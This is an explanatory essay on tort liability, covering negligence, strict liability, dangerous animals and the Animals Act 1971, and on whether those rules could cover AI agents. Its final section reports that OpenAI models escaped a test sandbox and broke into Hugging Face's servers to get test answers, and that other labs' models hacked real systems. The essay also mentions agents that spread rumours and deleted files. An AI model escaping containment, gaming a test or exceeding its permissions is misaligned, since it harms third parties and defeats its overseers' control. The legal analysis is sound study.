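# Liability for Dangerous Animals, Firearms and Defective Products, and Whether It Extends to AI Systems

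## How the law decides who pays for an accident

Tort law determines when someone who causes an injury must pay for it. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. Most accident suits are between people or companies, such as a driver and a cyclist or a hospital and a patient. Some accidents also involve a dog, a burst reservoir, a rifle or a badly designed machine, none of which can be sued or pay damages. Courts and legislatures then have to choose which person or company connected to the thing is liable, and over several centuries they have adopted quite different rules for different things. Generative AI systems, which write text, hold conversations and increasingly operate computers, now raise the same problem.

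In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures made most of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes for it: compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring harmful conduct and punishing it.

### What a plaintiff must prove

The person who sues is the plaintiff and the other side is the defendant. The ordinary accident claim is negligence, which means liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If a driver looking at a phone hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian has to prove five things.

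- Duty: the driver owed the pedestrian reasonable care. Drivers owe it to everyone on the road.
- Breach: the driver fell short of that care, here by looking at the phone.
- Factual cause: without the breach, the injury would not have happened. If the pedestrian stepped out so late that no driver could have stopped, the claim fails, phone or no phone.
- Proximate cause: the harm had a close enough connection to the breach. Usually this means that the driver could reasonably have anticipated it.
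- Damage: the pedestrian suffered a loss of a kind that courts compensate. A broken leg qualifies. Lost revenue with no physical injury behind it often does not.

Duty is rarely in dispute when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. *New Duty and Causation Analysis* reprints a passage in which the American Law Institute makes a duty of reasonable care the normal case. Many courts follow the Institute's summaries of doctrine, called Restatements. Judges may still limit or deny the duty for a whole class of cases on policy grounds. *Negligence*, a CALI casebook chapter, explains that the judge decides duty as a question of law, while the jury decides both kinds of cause. The exception therefore matters a lot to defendants, because a company that wins on duty does not have to face a jury.

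The plaintiff must prove each of these points, and *The Controversial Comment C* (Sanders 2009) ranks this rule among the most fundamental in tort law. The standard of proof is "more likely than not", meaning a likelihood above fifty percent (Robertson 2009). This standard can be harsh. If a patient had a 40% chance of survival under proper treatment and died after a doctor's mistake removed that chance, the family cannot show that the patient would probably have lived, so it recovers nothing under the traditional rule. Some courts make an exception in medical cases and award part of the damages, in proportion to the lost chance. Pressman (2026) wants courts to extend that exception to other torts, including product cases. A family who argued that a chatbot worsened an already life-threatening illness would face the same difficulty.

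Before a case reaches a jury, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case based on the complaint alone. The Supreme Court set the federal test in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), in a passage reprinted in the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*. The judge takes the alleged facts as true, but need not accept the plaintiff's legal conclusions, and decides whether those facts support a plausible claim. According to a memorandum from the U.S. Courts, some suits fail at this stage because the law offers no remedy, whatever the facts.

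When a judge refuses to dismiss a suit against an AI company, the judge has decided only that the claim may go forward, not that the company was careless or that its product hurt anyone. Such rulings still matter because most viable tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Early rulings may therefore make up most of the law on a new technology for years.

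### Negligence and the Hand formula

The best-known answer to how much care is reasonable comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug crew in New York Harbor adjusted the lines of a row of moored barges, and the row broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

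Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was also at fault. The judge named three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbor, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

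*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cost the victim 100. The injurer can take no care, moderate care or high care, and only the injurer's care affects the risk.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Injurer's cost under negligence | Injurer's cost under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
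| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Taking moderate care instead of none costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, so failing to take it is negligent. High care costs another 3 but reduces expected harm by only 2 more, so the law does not require it. P in the formula has to mean the part of the risk that the precaution would remove, not the whole risk. A court that applies the formula correctly sets the standard at moderate care. An injurer who meets that standard pays 3 and owes the victim nothing, even if an accident happens, while one who takes no care faces expected costs of 15, so a rational injurer takes moderate care.

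In practice, as Shavell concedes, courts roughly weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, usually guided by a sense of fairness, rather than making this calculation. They can also weigh only what they can observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which affects safety but is not covered by the negligence standard because no court could find it out. With an AI model, the court would need to know what further testing would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented, and the company knows far more about that than the person suing it. Industry standards help because courts treat a failure to follow them as strong evidence of negligence. Product law has a similar way of weighing risks against costs, called the risk-utility test.

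### Strict liability and how much of an activity goes on

Strict liability is liability for harm even when the defendant took reasonable care. The last column of the table shows the example under this rule. The injurer pays for care and for every accident, so the totals are 15, 13 and 14, and moderate care is again the cheapest choice. In this simple case, the choice of rule does not affect safety, but it does change who bears the remaining expected harm of 10. The victim bears it under negligence, and the injurer bears it under strict liability.

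People choose both how carefully and how often to do something. Suppose someone walks a dog that might bite strangers. Each walk requires moderate care, perhaps a leash, at a cost of 3, and still leaves expected harm of 10. Shavell's main point, which goes back to *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), concerns this remaining harm.

| Number of walks | Owner's total benefit | Benefit minus care (negligence) | Benefit minus care and expected harm (strict liability) |
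| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 37 | 27 |
| 2 | 60 | 54 | 34 |
| 3 | 69 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 71 | 59 | 19 |
| 5 | 70 | 55 | 5 |

The owner takes three walks under negligence and two under strict liability. The third walk is worth 9 to the owner and costs 3 in care, so an owner who never has to pay for bites that happen despite that care will take it. But it also exposes strangers to another 10 of expected harm, which leaves everyone together worse off by 4. Only strict liability makes the owner take that 10 into account when deciding whether to go.

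*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the general form. Let x be the cost of care each time, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm, and b(z) the benefit of doing the activity z times. The social goal is to maximize b(z) − z(x + p(x)h). A strictly liable injurer maximizes the same quantity, and so stops when the benefit of one more round falls to x + p(x)h. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care pays only x each time, and so continues until the benefit falls to x. The difference, p(x)h, is the expected harm that remains despite care. The two rules therefore lead to nearly the same amount of activity when care removes almost all the expected harm, but to very different amounts when much of it remains, as with blasting or vicious dogs.

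This argument is strong, but it rests on assumptions. The 1980 model leaves out risk aversion, the cost of running courts and the distribution of wealth, and it assumes that injurers can pay. Victims also choose how much of an activity to do. Pedestrians who know that drivers will compensate them have less reason to limit how much they walk along dangerous roads, and no rule based only on care gives both injurers and victims the right incentives about how much to do. The argument also assumes that less of the activity means less harm overall. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, expect machines to make far fewer harmful errors than the people they replace. If so, a rule that slows their adoption could increase accidents. The dispute about AI is therefore partly a factual one about how much harm remains after reasonable precautions and what people would use instead.

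American courts generally reserve this kind of strict liability for activities that are uncommon and stay highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Shavell (2018) thinks requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake, because it exempts common activities however dangerous they are.

The main rival reason for strict liability is fairness to the victim. Someone who exposes strangers to a danger for private gain should not leave them to pay for the harm, whether or not a different rule would have changed anyone's behavior. This intuition is powerful, but corrective justice, the philosophical theory closest to it, gives it only uncertain support. In its classical form, that theory requires a *wrongdoer* to compensate the victim, and a careful injurer may have done no wrong. More broadly, *Of Immanence and Lizard Lips* (2022), by reporters for the Restatement (Third) of Torts, argues that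 theory gives little help with everyday questions of tort law.

### Liability after the harm, regulation before it

A tort suit begins after someone gets hurt, but a safety regulator can set a standard, inspect, and fine a company that has not yet injured anyone. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points. Liability works better when the company understands the risk better than the regulator does, and it saves administrative costs because nobody litigates accidents that never happen. Regulation works better when the company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims would probably never sue. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984), finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because each has gaps.

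Van der Merwe and colleagues apply the comparison to the most capable AI models and give tort law a useful but secondary role. Courts can judge new kinds of accident without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and an industry will find fifty state court systems harder to capture than one regulator. But lawsuits can take years, and some harms, such as election interference, do not injure anyone physically or damage property. If they had to choose between the two, van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation. Unless a legislature provides otherwise, a court can still find that a company that obeyed every regulation took too little care.

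### The parties to an AI dispute

AI cases often involve three parties: the developer, who builds the model; the deployer, who offers it in a service, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot; and the user, who gives it tasks. One company is often both developer and deployer. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using accounts, to reach a goal with little supervision. Unlike an agent in the ordinary sense, a person who acts for someone else, an AI agent cannot answer in court for what it does.

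No AI system is a legal person. The law treats corporations as persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, so a plaintiff who wins has something to collect. An AI system has no assets, and Guerra and colleagues add that the threat of damages cannot deter a machine with no wealth or freedom to lose. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic personhood" for autonomous robots, which might have come with registration, minimum capital and insurance, but it never became law. Several American states have instead passed laws denying AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). A Missouri bill that Didonna (2026) describes in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* would also declare AI systems incapable of bearing fault or liability.

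There is a case for keeping AI personhood as a legal option. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), argues that when a highly autonomous agent causes harm, it may be hard to show that any particular human or company was at fault, and that an agent with legal standing and goals of its own could respond to legal incentives. The problem is that victims might not be paid. Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, reproduces the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, which treats personhood as a grant of limited liability. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread a business across many of them, each with too little capital to pay the people it harms. One defect in a shared model could also cause harm through all of them at once. The risk of unpaid victims seems more serious than the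 difficulty of proving fault, at least until someone shows how to make the entities hold enough capital.

For now, a plaintiff has to find a person or a company to sue. Five questions mostly determine whether a rule for dogs, guns or factory machines helps identify the right defendant.

- Who controls it? A dog's owner holds the leash. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it or shut it off, but has much less power over copies that other people have downloaded. Control is also one reason why employers answer for their employees' torts, under the doctrine of vicarious liability.
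- Who could foresee the harm? Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable" concept in practice. AI companies' public warnings about misuse make it harder for them to plead surprise.
- Did a third person's choice intervene? The modern tendency is to let the defendant off if that person's misuse was unforeseeable. Some courts have gone further and protected gun makers even against claims over foreseeable misuse.
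- Who can prove what happened? Someone whose bank password a thief stole with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI played any part, let alone which model.
- Who can pay? A company can lose no more than it has. Beyond that point a larger possible disaster adds nothing to its financial reasons for care, and the victims bear the rest.

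## Dangerous animals, and AI agents compared to dogs and wolves

A dog can't be sued, so if anyone pays for a bite, it is usually the dog's keeper, the person who owns or controls it. How easily the victim can recover damages depends mostly on the kind of animal and what the keeper knew about it. Several lawyers have proposed similar rules for AI agents, which, like animals, do things nobody told them to do and have no money to pay damages.

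### Wild animals, tame animals and the first bite

English judges worked out the basic rule in the nineteenth century. In *May v Burdett* (1846), a woman bitten by a monkey sued its owner without alleging that he had secured it carelessly. The owner argued that she had to allege carelessness, but the court held that someone who keeps an animal knowing that it tends to attack people is liable when it does, without proof of carelessness.

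In *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890), an elephant on public show attacked and injured the plaintiff. The jury found that this particular elephant was not dangerous to people and that its exhibitors knew of no danger. The exhibitors were still liable, because elephants as a class are dangerous. The keeper of a wild animal therefore cannot escape liability by claiming not to have known it was dangerous.

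Under the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly", the keeper of a tame animal such as a dog or a horse is strictly liable only if the keeper knew that the animal was dangerous. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, illustrates the difference between wild and tame animals with a farmer's pet named Fang. If Fang is a wolf and kills two of a neighbor's chickens, the farmer has to pay for them, even if Fang had always been gentle. If Fang is a Chihuahua, the neighbor may get nothing without evidence of earlier violence.

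Lawyers often describe the scienter rule as "one free bite". *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) traces the phrase to the idea that the first bite puts the owner on notice. The phrase is a slight exaggeration, because a dog that lunges at strangers also puts its owner on notice, even if it has never bitten anyone. A victim can also usually sue for negligence if, for example, the owner left the gate open.

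In a 1967 report that the Court of Appeal quoted in *Ford v Seymour Williams* (2021), the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reforming English law, gave two reasons for treating a dog known to be dangerous the same way as a tiger. Someone who knowingly keeps a savage Alsatian (German shepherd) creates as much of a special risk as someone who keeps a tiger. The victim may also be less prepared for the dog, because it looks harmless and is in effect a "wolf in sheep's clothing". Shavell's argument about activity levels also supports this treatment, since the expected harm from a vicious dog is high even when its owner is careful.

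The American Restatement has matching provisions. Section 22 of its current volume on physical and emotional harm makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm the animal causes. An animal is wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. Under Section 23, an owner or possessor who knows or has reason to know that an animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category is strictly liable for physical harm resulting from those tendencies. The corresponding sections of the older Restatement (Second) are 507 and 509.

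Most American states have also passed dog-bite statutes. Many of these don't require the owner to have known the dog was dangerous, even though dogs are common and rarely hurt anyone. Section 3342 of California's Civil Code makes an owner liable to anyone the dog bites in a public place or lawfully in a private one, even if the dog had never been vicious before. The section covers only bites, so a cyclist whom a dog knocks over still has to rely on the common law. Florida has a similar statute but generally protects owners who put up a prominent sign with the words "Bad Dog", unless the victim is under six or the owner was negligent.

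Under section 833 of the German Civil Code, an animal's keeper must compensate anyone it injures, even if the keeper was not at fault and did not know the animal was dangerous. If a domestic animal serves the keeper's occupation, business or livelihood, as a farmer's cows do, the keeper can avoid liability by proving that they supervised it with reasonable care or that the damage would have happened even with such care. A pet owner therefore faces a stricter rule than a business that keeps domestic animals. Applied to AI, this rule would favor a company that runs agents for profit over a hobbyist who runs one at home, which seems backwards if the company's agents do more damage.

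### The Animals Act 1971

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced the common-law rules of strict liability for dangerous animals. Under the Act, a keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal. If a child under 16 owns or possesses it, the head of the household is also a keeper. Someone who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes one. A person who takes in a stray only to return it or to stop it doing damage does not become its keeper.

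A dangerous species has to meet two requirements. It is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands, and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. Tigers meet both requirements. Horses can do plenty of damage, but they are not a dangerous species because they are commonly domesticated.

The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes, subject to a few defences. In the House of Lords case *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), Lord Nicholls explained that this is so even if the keeper took every precaution against escape or did not realize the animal was dangerous.

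For any other species, section 2(2) of the Act sets three conditions, and the victim has to satisfy all of them.

- (a) Likely or severe damage: the animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
- (b) Unusual characteristics: that likelihood came from characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
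- (c) Knowledge: the keeper knew of those characteristics. What an employee in charge of the animal knew also counts.

The keeper has a defence if the damage was wholly the victim's fault or if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. Employees do not voluntarily accept a risk just because it comes with the job. Trespassers cannot recover if the animal was not kept there as a guard, or if keeping it there as a guard was not unreasonable. In *Cummings v Granger* (1977), an untrained Alsatian loose in a scrap yard at night attacked a woman who had come in. Her claim met all three conditions for liability, but she lost because she was trespassing and had accepted the risk.

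None of the three conditions applies when a dog kills or injures livestock. The keeper is liable without proof of knowledge, so a farmer whose sheep is killed by a dog has less to prove than a postman bitten by one.

Judges have called section 2(2) opaque, tortuous and inept. The judgment in a rider's failed claim, reproduced in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025), notes that such criticism has gone on for fifty years. Most of the difficulty comes from condition (b).

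### The bolting horses

One night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from work in Devon when a horse crashed into his car and badly injured him. The horse belonged to Andrew and Susan Henley, who kept it in a field with two ponies about a mile away. Something had terrified the animals, but nobody found out what. They broke through an electric fence and a second barrier behind it, ran up a track and followed a minor road to the main road.

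Mirvahedy first claimed that the Henleys had been negligent in not fencing the field properly. The trial judge found the fencing adequate, so the negligence claim failed and only the claim under the Animals Act remained. The judge then considered the Act's three conditions in turn.

Condition (a) was easily met because, although a loose horse may be unlikely to injure anyone, an injury from an animal weighing half a ton is likely to be severe. Condition (c) was also easily met, because Susan Henley, an experienced horsewoman, readily agreed that frightened horses run away and may ignore obstacles. The judge reluctantly accepted that condition (b) was met too, but he dismissed the claim because he found that the horses' panic had not caused the crash directly enough. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), because the horses were still behaving as terrified horses do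 and had run into the vehicles rather than being hit by them.

The main dispute was about condition (b). A horse does not ordinarily smash through fences, but any horse may do so if it is frightened enough. The Henleys argued that the Act covers only behavior that is abnormal for the species, and that their horses had behaved normally. They had some support from *Breeden v Lampard* (1985), in which a young horse kicked out and broke another rider's leg. One judge in that case could not believe that Parliament had meant to impose liability for behavior essentially normal for the whole species. But *Cummings* supported Mirvahedy, because any Alsatian left to guard a yard at night might attack an intruder.

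The House of Lords decided for Mirvahedy by three votes to two. Horses normally bolt only in particular circumstances, when something frightens them, which satisfied condition (b). The condition still excludes some dangers. Lord Nicholls, quoted in the case summary *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, gave the example of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury would probably be severe, but it would result from the cow's weight, which is a normal characteristic of cows at all times.

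The Henleys kept ordinary horses behind an adequate fence, but they were still liable because they knew what every horse owner knows about how horses behave. Lord Nicholls saw a case for and against this result. People who choose to keep an animal that they know can be dangerous should perhaps bear the risk, but the ordinary risks of common animals may be "part of the normal give and take of life". He thought that Parliament had to choose between these views and that the court's job was only to interpret the statute.

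*Ford* then concerned how much a keeper has to know. In 2018 a horse named Tommy stopped during a hunt, reared, and fell backwards onto his rider, Lisa Ford, a groom. Tommy died a few minutes later. The trial judge found that he had probably suffered a catastrophic internal failure, most likely of the heart or blood vessels, and that the pain had made him rear. The stable's owner knew that horses rear, but even experienced riders did not generally know that an internal injury could cause it, so Ford lost at trial and on appeal.

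Earlier cases had established that a keeper need only know that the species has the characteristic, not that the particular animal does. *Court of Appeal provides welcome confirmation on the Animals Act 1971* (Jeffs, 2022) explains that *Ford* also requires the keeper to have some knowledge that the characteristic may appear in the circumstances in which it did. The court denied that this came close to requiring negligence. *Ford* may be the more useful of the two horse cases for thinking about AI, because it deals with a known kind of bad behavior and an unknown trigger.

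### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, began comparing autonomous machines to canines while teaching about self-driving cars. He has since developed the comparison with two Harvard colleagues, law professor Jonathan Zittrain and AI scientist Josh Joseph. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock rates AI agents on two scales, domestication and dangerousness. Domestication is how closely an agent is tied to a responsible person or company and how well they can control it. Dangerousness is how much harm the agent could do, which increases considerably if it has access to money. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives further examples.

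| Type | Clear owner? | Danger | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pomeranian | Yes | Low | An Air Canada chatbot that offered an unauthorized discount; a New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips |
| Pit bull | Yes | High | Military AI; a system that helps decide which emergency-room patients to treat first |
| Fox | No | Low | An agent that spread false rumors about a programmer who had rejected its code; an open-source model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
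| Wolf | No | High | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock compares AI agents to different kinds of canines. Owners are responsible for both Pomeranians and pit bulls, but pit bulls need closer regulation. Society mostly tolerates foxes, such as open-source models, though a model's creator could still be liable for deliberately releasing a malicious one or for extreme carelessness. Wolves are agents whose victims have nobody to sue. Weinstock expects them to appear when agents delegate work to other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can trace a harm back to a human. He also worries about strays, which are agents that someone started and forgot.

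His most practical suggestion is a digital dog collar that identifies an agent's owner. A bank's website could refuse entry to any agent without one, and an online shop could let some agents browse but not buy. In the long run, he wants to bring foxes and wolves under the same rules as domesticated agents, perhaps through something like incorporation. But as discussed earlier, an artificial person may have no money to pay its victims.

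Weinstock's scheme seems better suited to deciding which agents to let in than to deciding who pays for the harm they cause. Weinstock takes inspiration from the medieval Charter of the Forest, whose rules on dogs mostly applied before any harm occurred. The charter required inspections every three years to check that owners had cut claws from their dogs' forefeet, so that the dogs could not chase the king's deer. This resembles a licensing system more than a rule for compensating victims.

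The labels can also mislead someone who knows animal law, where the keeper of a pet wolf faces the strictest rule. Weinstock's wolf has no keeper. Farrar's example of the wolf problem is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the agents involved came from OpenAI, so they were more like wolves that had escaped from a known zoo.

An AI agent may seem ownerless because its owner abandoned it or because nobody can find out who the owner is. Under the Animals Act, the last keeper of an abandoned animal stays liable until someone else takes over. A similar rule for AI agents would make the person who launched an abandoned agent liable for what it did years later. An identifier, like a dog's collar, would help when the owner is unknown, but only if websites check it, because a criminal's agent will have a stolen identifier or none at all.

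An AI agent's identification, like a dog's collar, also has to name a person or company. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that penalizing an agent's own identification number would achieve little, because the user could start another copy under a new number.

### Adapting the Animals Act to AI agents

Krook focuses mainly on crimes that nobody meant to commit. In one of his scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent hires people online and sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the people the agent hired may not have known what they were part of. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) identifies the same difficulty in tort law, where the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

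Among other proposals, Krook suggests a new statute modeled on the Animals Act, with the user as the agent's keeper. An agent might count as a "dangerous species" if it had known criminal features, lacked safeguards or ran on an open-source model that nobody had tested properly. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be liable for the resulting harm, regardless of intent.

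Krook then raises an objection to his own idea. If an agent has never behaved dangerously before, its user has no prior knowledge of the danger and is not liable. This could happen often if misbehavior is random and sporadic.

The objection is a good one against the scienter rule, but Krook's proposal conflates two parts of the Act. The keeper's knowledge matters only for species that are not dangerous. If Parliament classed certain agents as a dangerous species, their keepers would be liable for the first incident, however surprising it was. The classification is the harder problem, because the Act's definition of a dangerous species excludes commonly domesticated ones, and ordinary people and businesses already use AI agents widely. A new statute would need a different test, perhaps based on what an agent can do, such as move money or run code on other people's computers.

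If agents instead counted as tame, the horse cases would help victims in one respect. A user could be liable without having seen this agent misbehave, as long as the user knew that agents of this kind sometimes do, for example from the developer's published test results showing that they delete files without permission. But under *Ford*, a user who did not know that this could happen in circumstances like these would still not be liable. Sporadic misbehavior is therefore about the worst case for victims, because nobody may know what triggers it.

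A simpler solution is to drop the knowledge requirement, as some American dog-bite statutes do. A legislature could make an agent's keeper liable for specified harms from the first incident, but some keepers would then pay for accidents that they could neither predict nor prevent. Dog owners in California already face this risk, though they can reduce it by keeping the dog indoors.

Whether this is fair to users depends on who the keeper is, and Krook's choice of keeper looks doubtful. Under the Animals Act, a keeper owns the animal or possesses it. Someone who subscribes to an agent running on a developer's servers neither owns nor possesses it in any ordinary sense. The developer owns the model, runs it and can shut it off, so the developer is the more natural keeper. A user who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer fits the role better.

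An animal can also have more than one keeper. In *Flack v Hudson*, an earlier case that the Court of Appeal described in *Mirvahedy*, a horse bolted when a tractor approached. Its owner knew that farm machinery frightened it, but its rider did not, and the court held that one keeper could be liable to the other. A developer that knew of a model's harmful tendencies and did not disclose them would be in much the same position as that owner.

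### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

The comparison works best for an agent that acts without detailed instructions. Unlike a hammer, which does nothing until someone swings it, a dog or an AI agent can cause harm that its keeper never wanted. Neither can pay for that harm, but a person or company usually chose to keep it and benefits from doing so. Animal law shows that courts can hold a keeper liable without deciding what the animal was thinking.

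Lior accepts the resemblance but thinks the analogy is poor. She first objects that the distinction between wild and tame animals adds nothing, because both categories will most likely lead to strict liability. This seems wrong about the first incident under the common-law scienter rule. Under that rule, a keeper who had no reason to think a tame animal dangerous is liable only if negligent, and for a new AI system the first incident could be the expensive one.

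Her argument that nobody can sort AI systems into wild and tame is stronger. Developers train every system for some human purpose, so all of them are domesticated in a technical sense. Yet even a system with an innocent purpose can behave unpredictably, for reasons its makers cannot fully explain. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what to expect of them, while a new AI model may have been in public use for only a few weeks.

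Scherer suggested treating especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals and systems with a proven safety record like tame ones. That would handle the extremes, but in between, the same model can be harmless while it only answers questions and dangerous once its user connects it to a bank account. A workable rule would probably have to classify the model together with its permissions, an approach with no obvious parallel in animal law.

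Lior also objects that animals have their own needs and are not designed by people, whereas AI systems are built to serve human purposes. This overstates the difference for dogs, which breeders have shaped for herding, guarding and hunting. The objection is more useful for deciding whom to hold liable. A dog has no manufacturer with design documents and test results, so it makes sense to focus on the keeper. An AI system does have such a manufacturer, and a rule that held only the user liable could let off the company best able to prevent the harm. Lior prefers to compare AI systems to employees, whose employers are liable for their torts.

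AI agents also differ from dogs because they can be copied. One Labrador's bite is little evidence about another Labrador, and the scienter rule usually depends on the history of a single dog. But if one copy of a model wrecks a company's database, every other copy may have the same flaw. The developer could learn of it from the first complaint, long before most users did. It would then make little sense to allow each user a free bite, and even the developer's free bite might have to end with the first credible report.

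Updates complicate this further. A developer can fix a dangerous habit overnight in every copy it hosts, which no dog owner can do, but an update can also introduce a habit that no user has seen before. Copies that people have already downloaded may keep the old flaw. A court would therefore have to ask what the keeper knew about a particular version at a particular time.

Even if agents were classified perfectly, strict liability for animals would not cover many of the harms they now cause. Under the Restatement, it applies only to physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to property. Someone who lost savings because of an agent, or whose reputation was damaged by false rumors it spread, would need a different claim unless a legislature widened the rule.

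## The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and the law of abnormally dangerous activities

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, though nobody had told them to. Lawyers have since compared such models to a leaking reservoir or a charge of dynamite. People who store or use such things may be strictly liable for the resulting damage.

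### The break-in and its discovery

In its own account, published on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had weakened their safeguards to find out the most they could do. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

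The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 AI agents, according to a complaint California later filed, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) cites an independent report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which suggests there were as many as 1,200 at the peak. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets.

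Hugging Face stopped the agents and reported the attack to US law enforcement on July 16, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). On July 28, OpenAI said the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more during other tests.

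In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's model Claude attacked three organizations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on July 31 that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that his company would not take legal action "at this time". His remarks appear in Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve documents about the incident and to stop this kind of testing until it could show the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

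### The reservoir and the tannery

The English rule on dangerous escapes comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a case about a flooded mine. John Rylands had a reservoir built to supply his steam-powered cotton mill. The builders found old mineshafts under the site, but nobody realized they connected to a mine belonging to Thomas Fletcher. Water burst into the mine in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher had to close it. The House of Lords held Rylands liable even though he himself had not been careless.

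Lord Blackburn had stated the rule in a lower court, where he said that anyone who brings onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at their own peril. The House of Lords limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which judges have come to read as extraordinary ones. Two other reservoirs had recently burst and killed more than 300 people between them, which may have helped Fletcher.

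*Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) narrowed the rule by requiring a claimant to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the type of harm, though not how the escape would happen. Workers at a tannery had spilled solvent over many years, and it seeped into the ground and reached a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The water company had to find another source but could not recover the cost, because nobody at the tannery could reasonably have foreseen, when the spills happened, that they would contaminate a water supply.

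A company in Hugging Face's position could probably meet that requirement under English law. OpenAI may not have foreseen how its models would escape, but a break-in at another company is the type of harm to expect from the escape of models that were built and told to break into computers.

The rule also requires claimants to have an interest in the land that the escape harmed, because the House of Lords in *Transco v Stockport* (2003) treated it as part of private nuisance, the tort that protects people's use of their land. This limit is harder to overcome, since an intrusion into a company's servers has little to do with its land. The UK Human Rights Blog suggests there is a case for a broader rule, because victims may be unable to find out what went wrong inside an AI model. But it says English courts are unlikely to create one while negligence covers most incidents.

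### The American test and Judge Posner's tank car

American courts broadened the reservoir rule into strict liability for activities that are uncommon and unavoidably risky. Lawyers call these activities "abnormally dangerous", or "ultrahazardous" in older texts. Blasting is the standard example.

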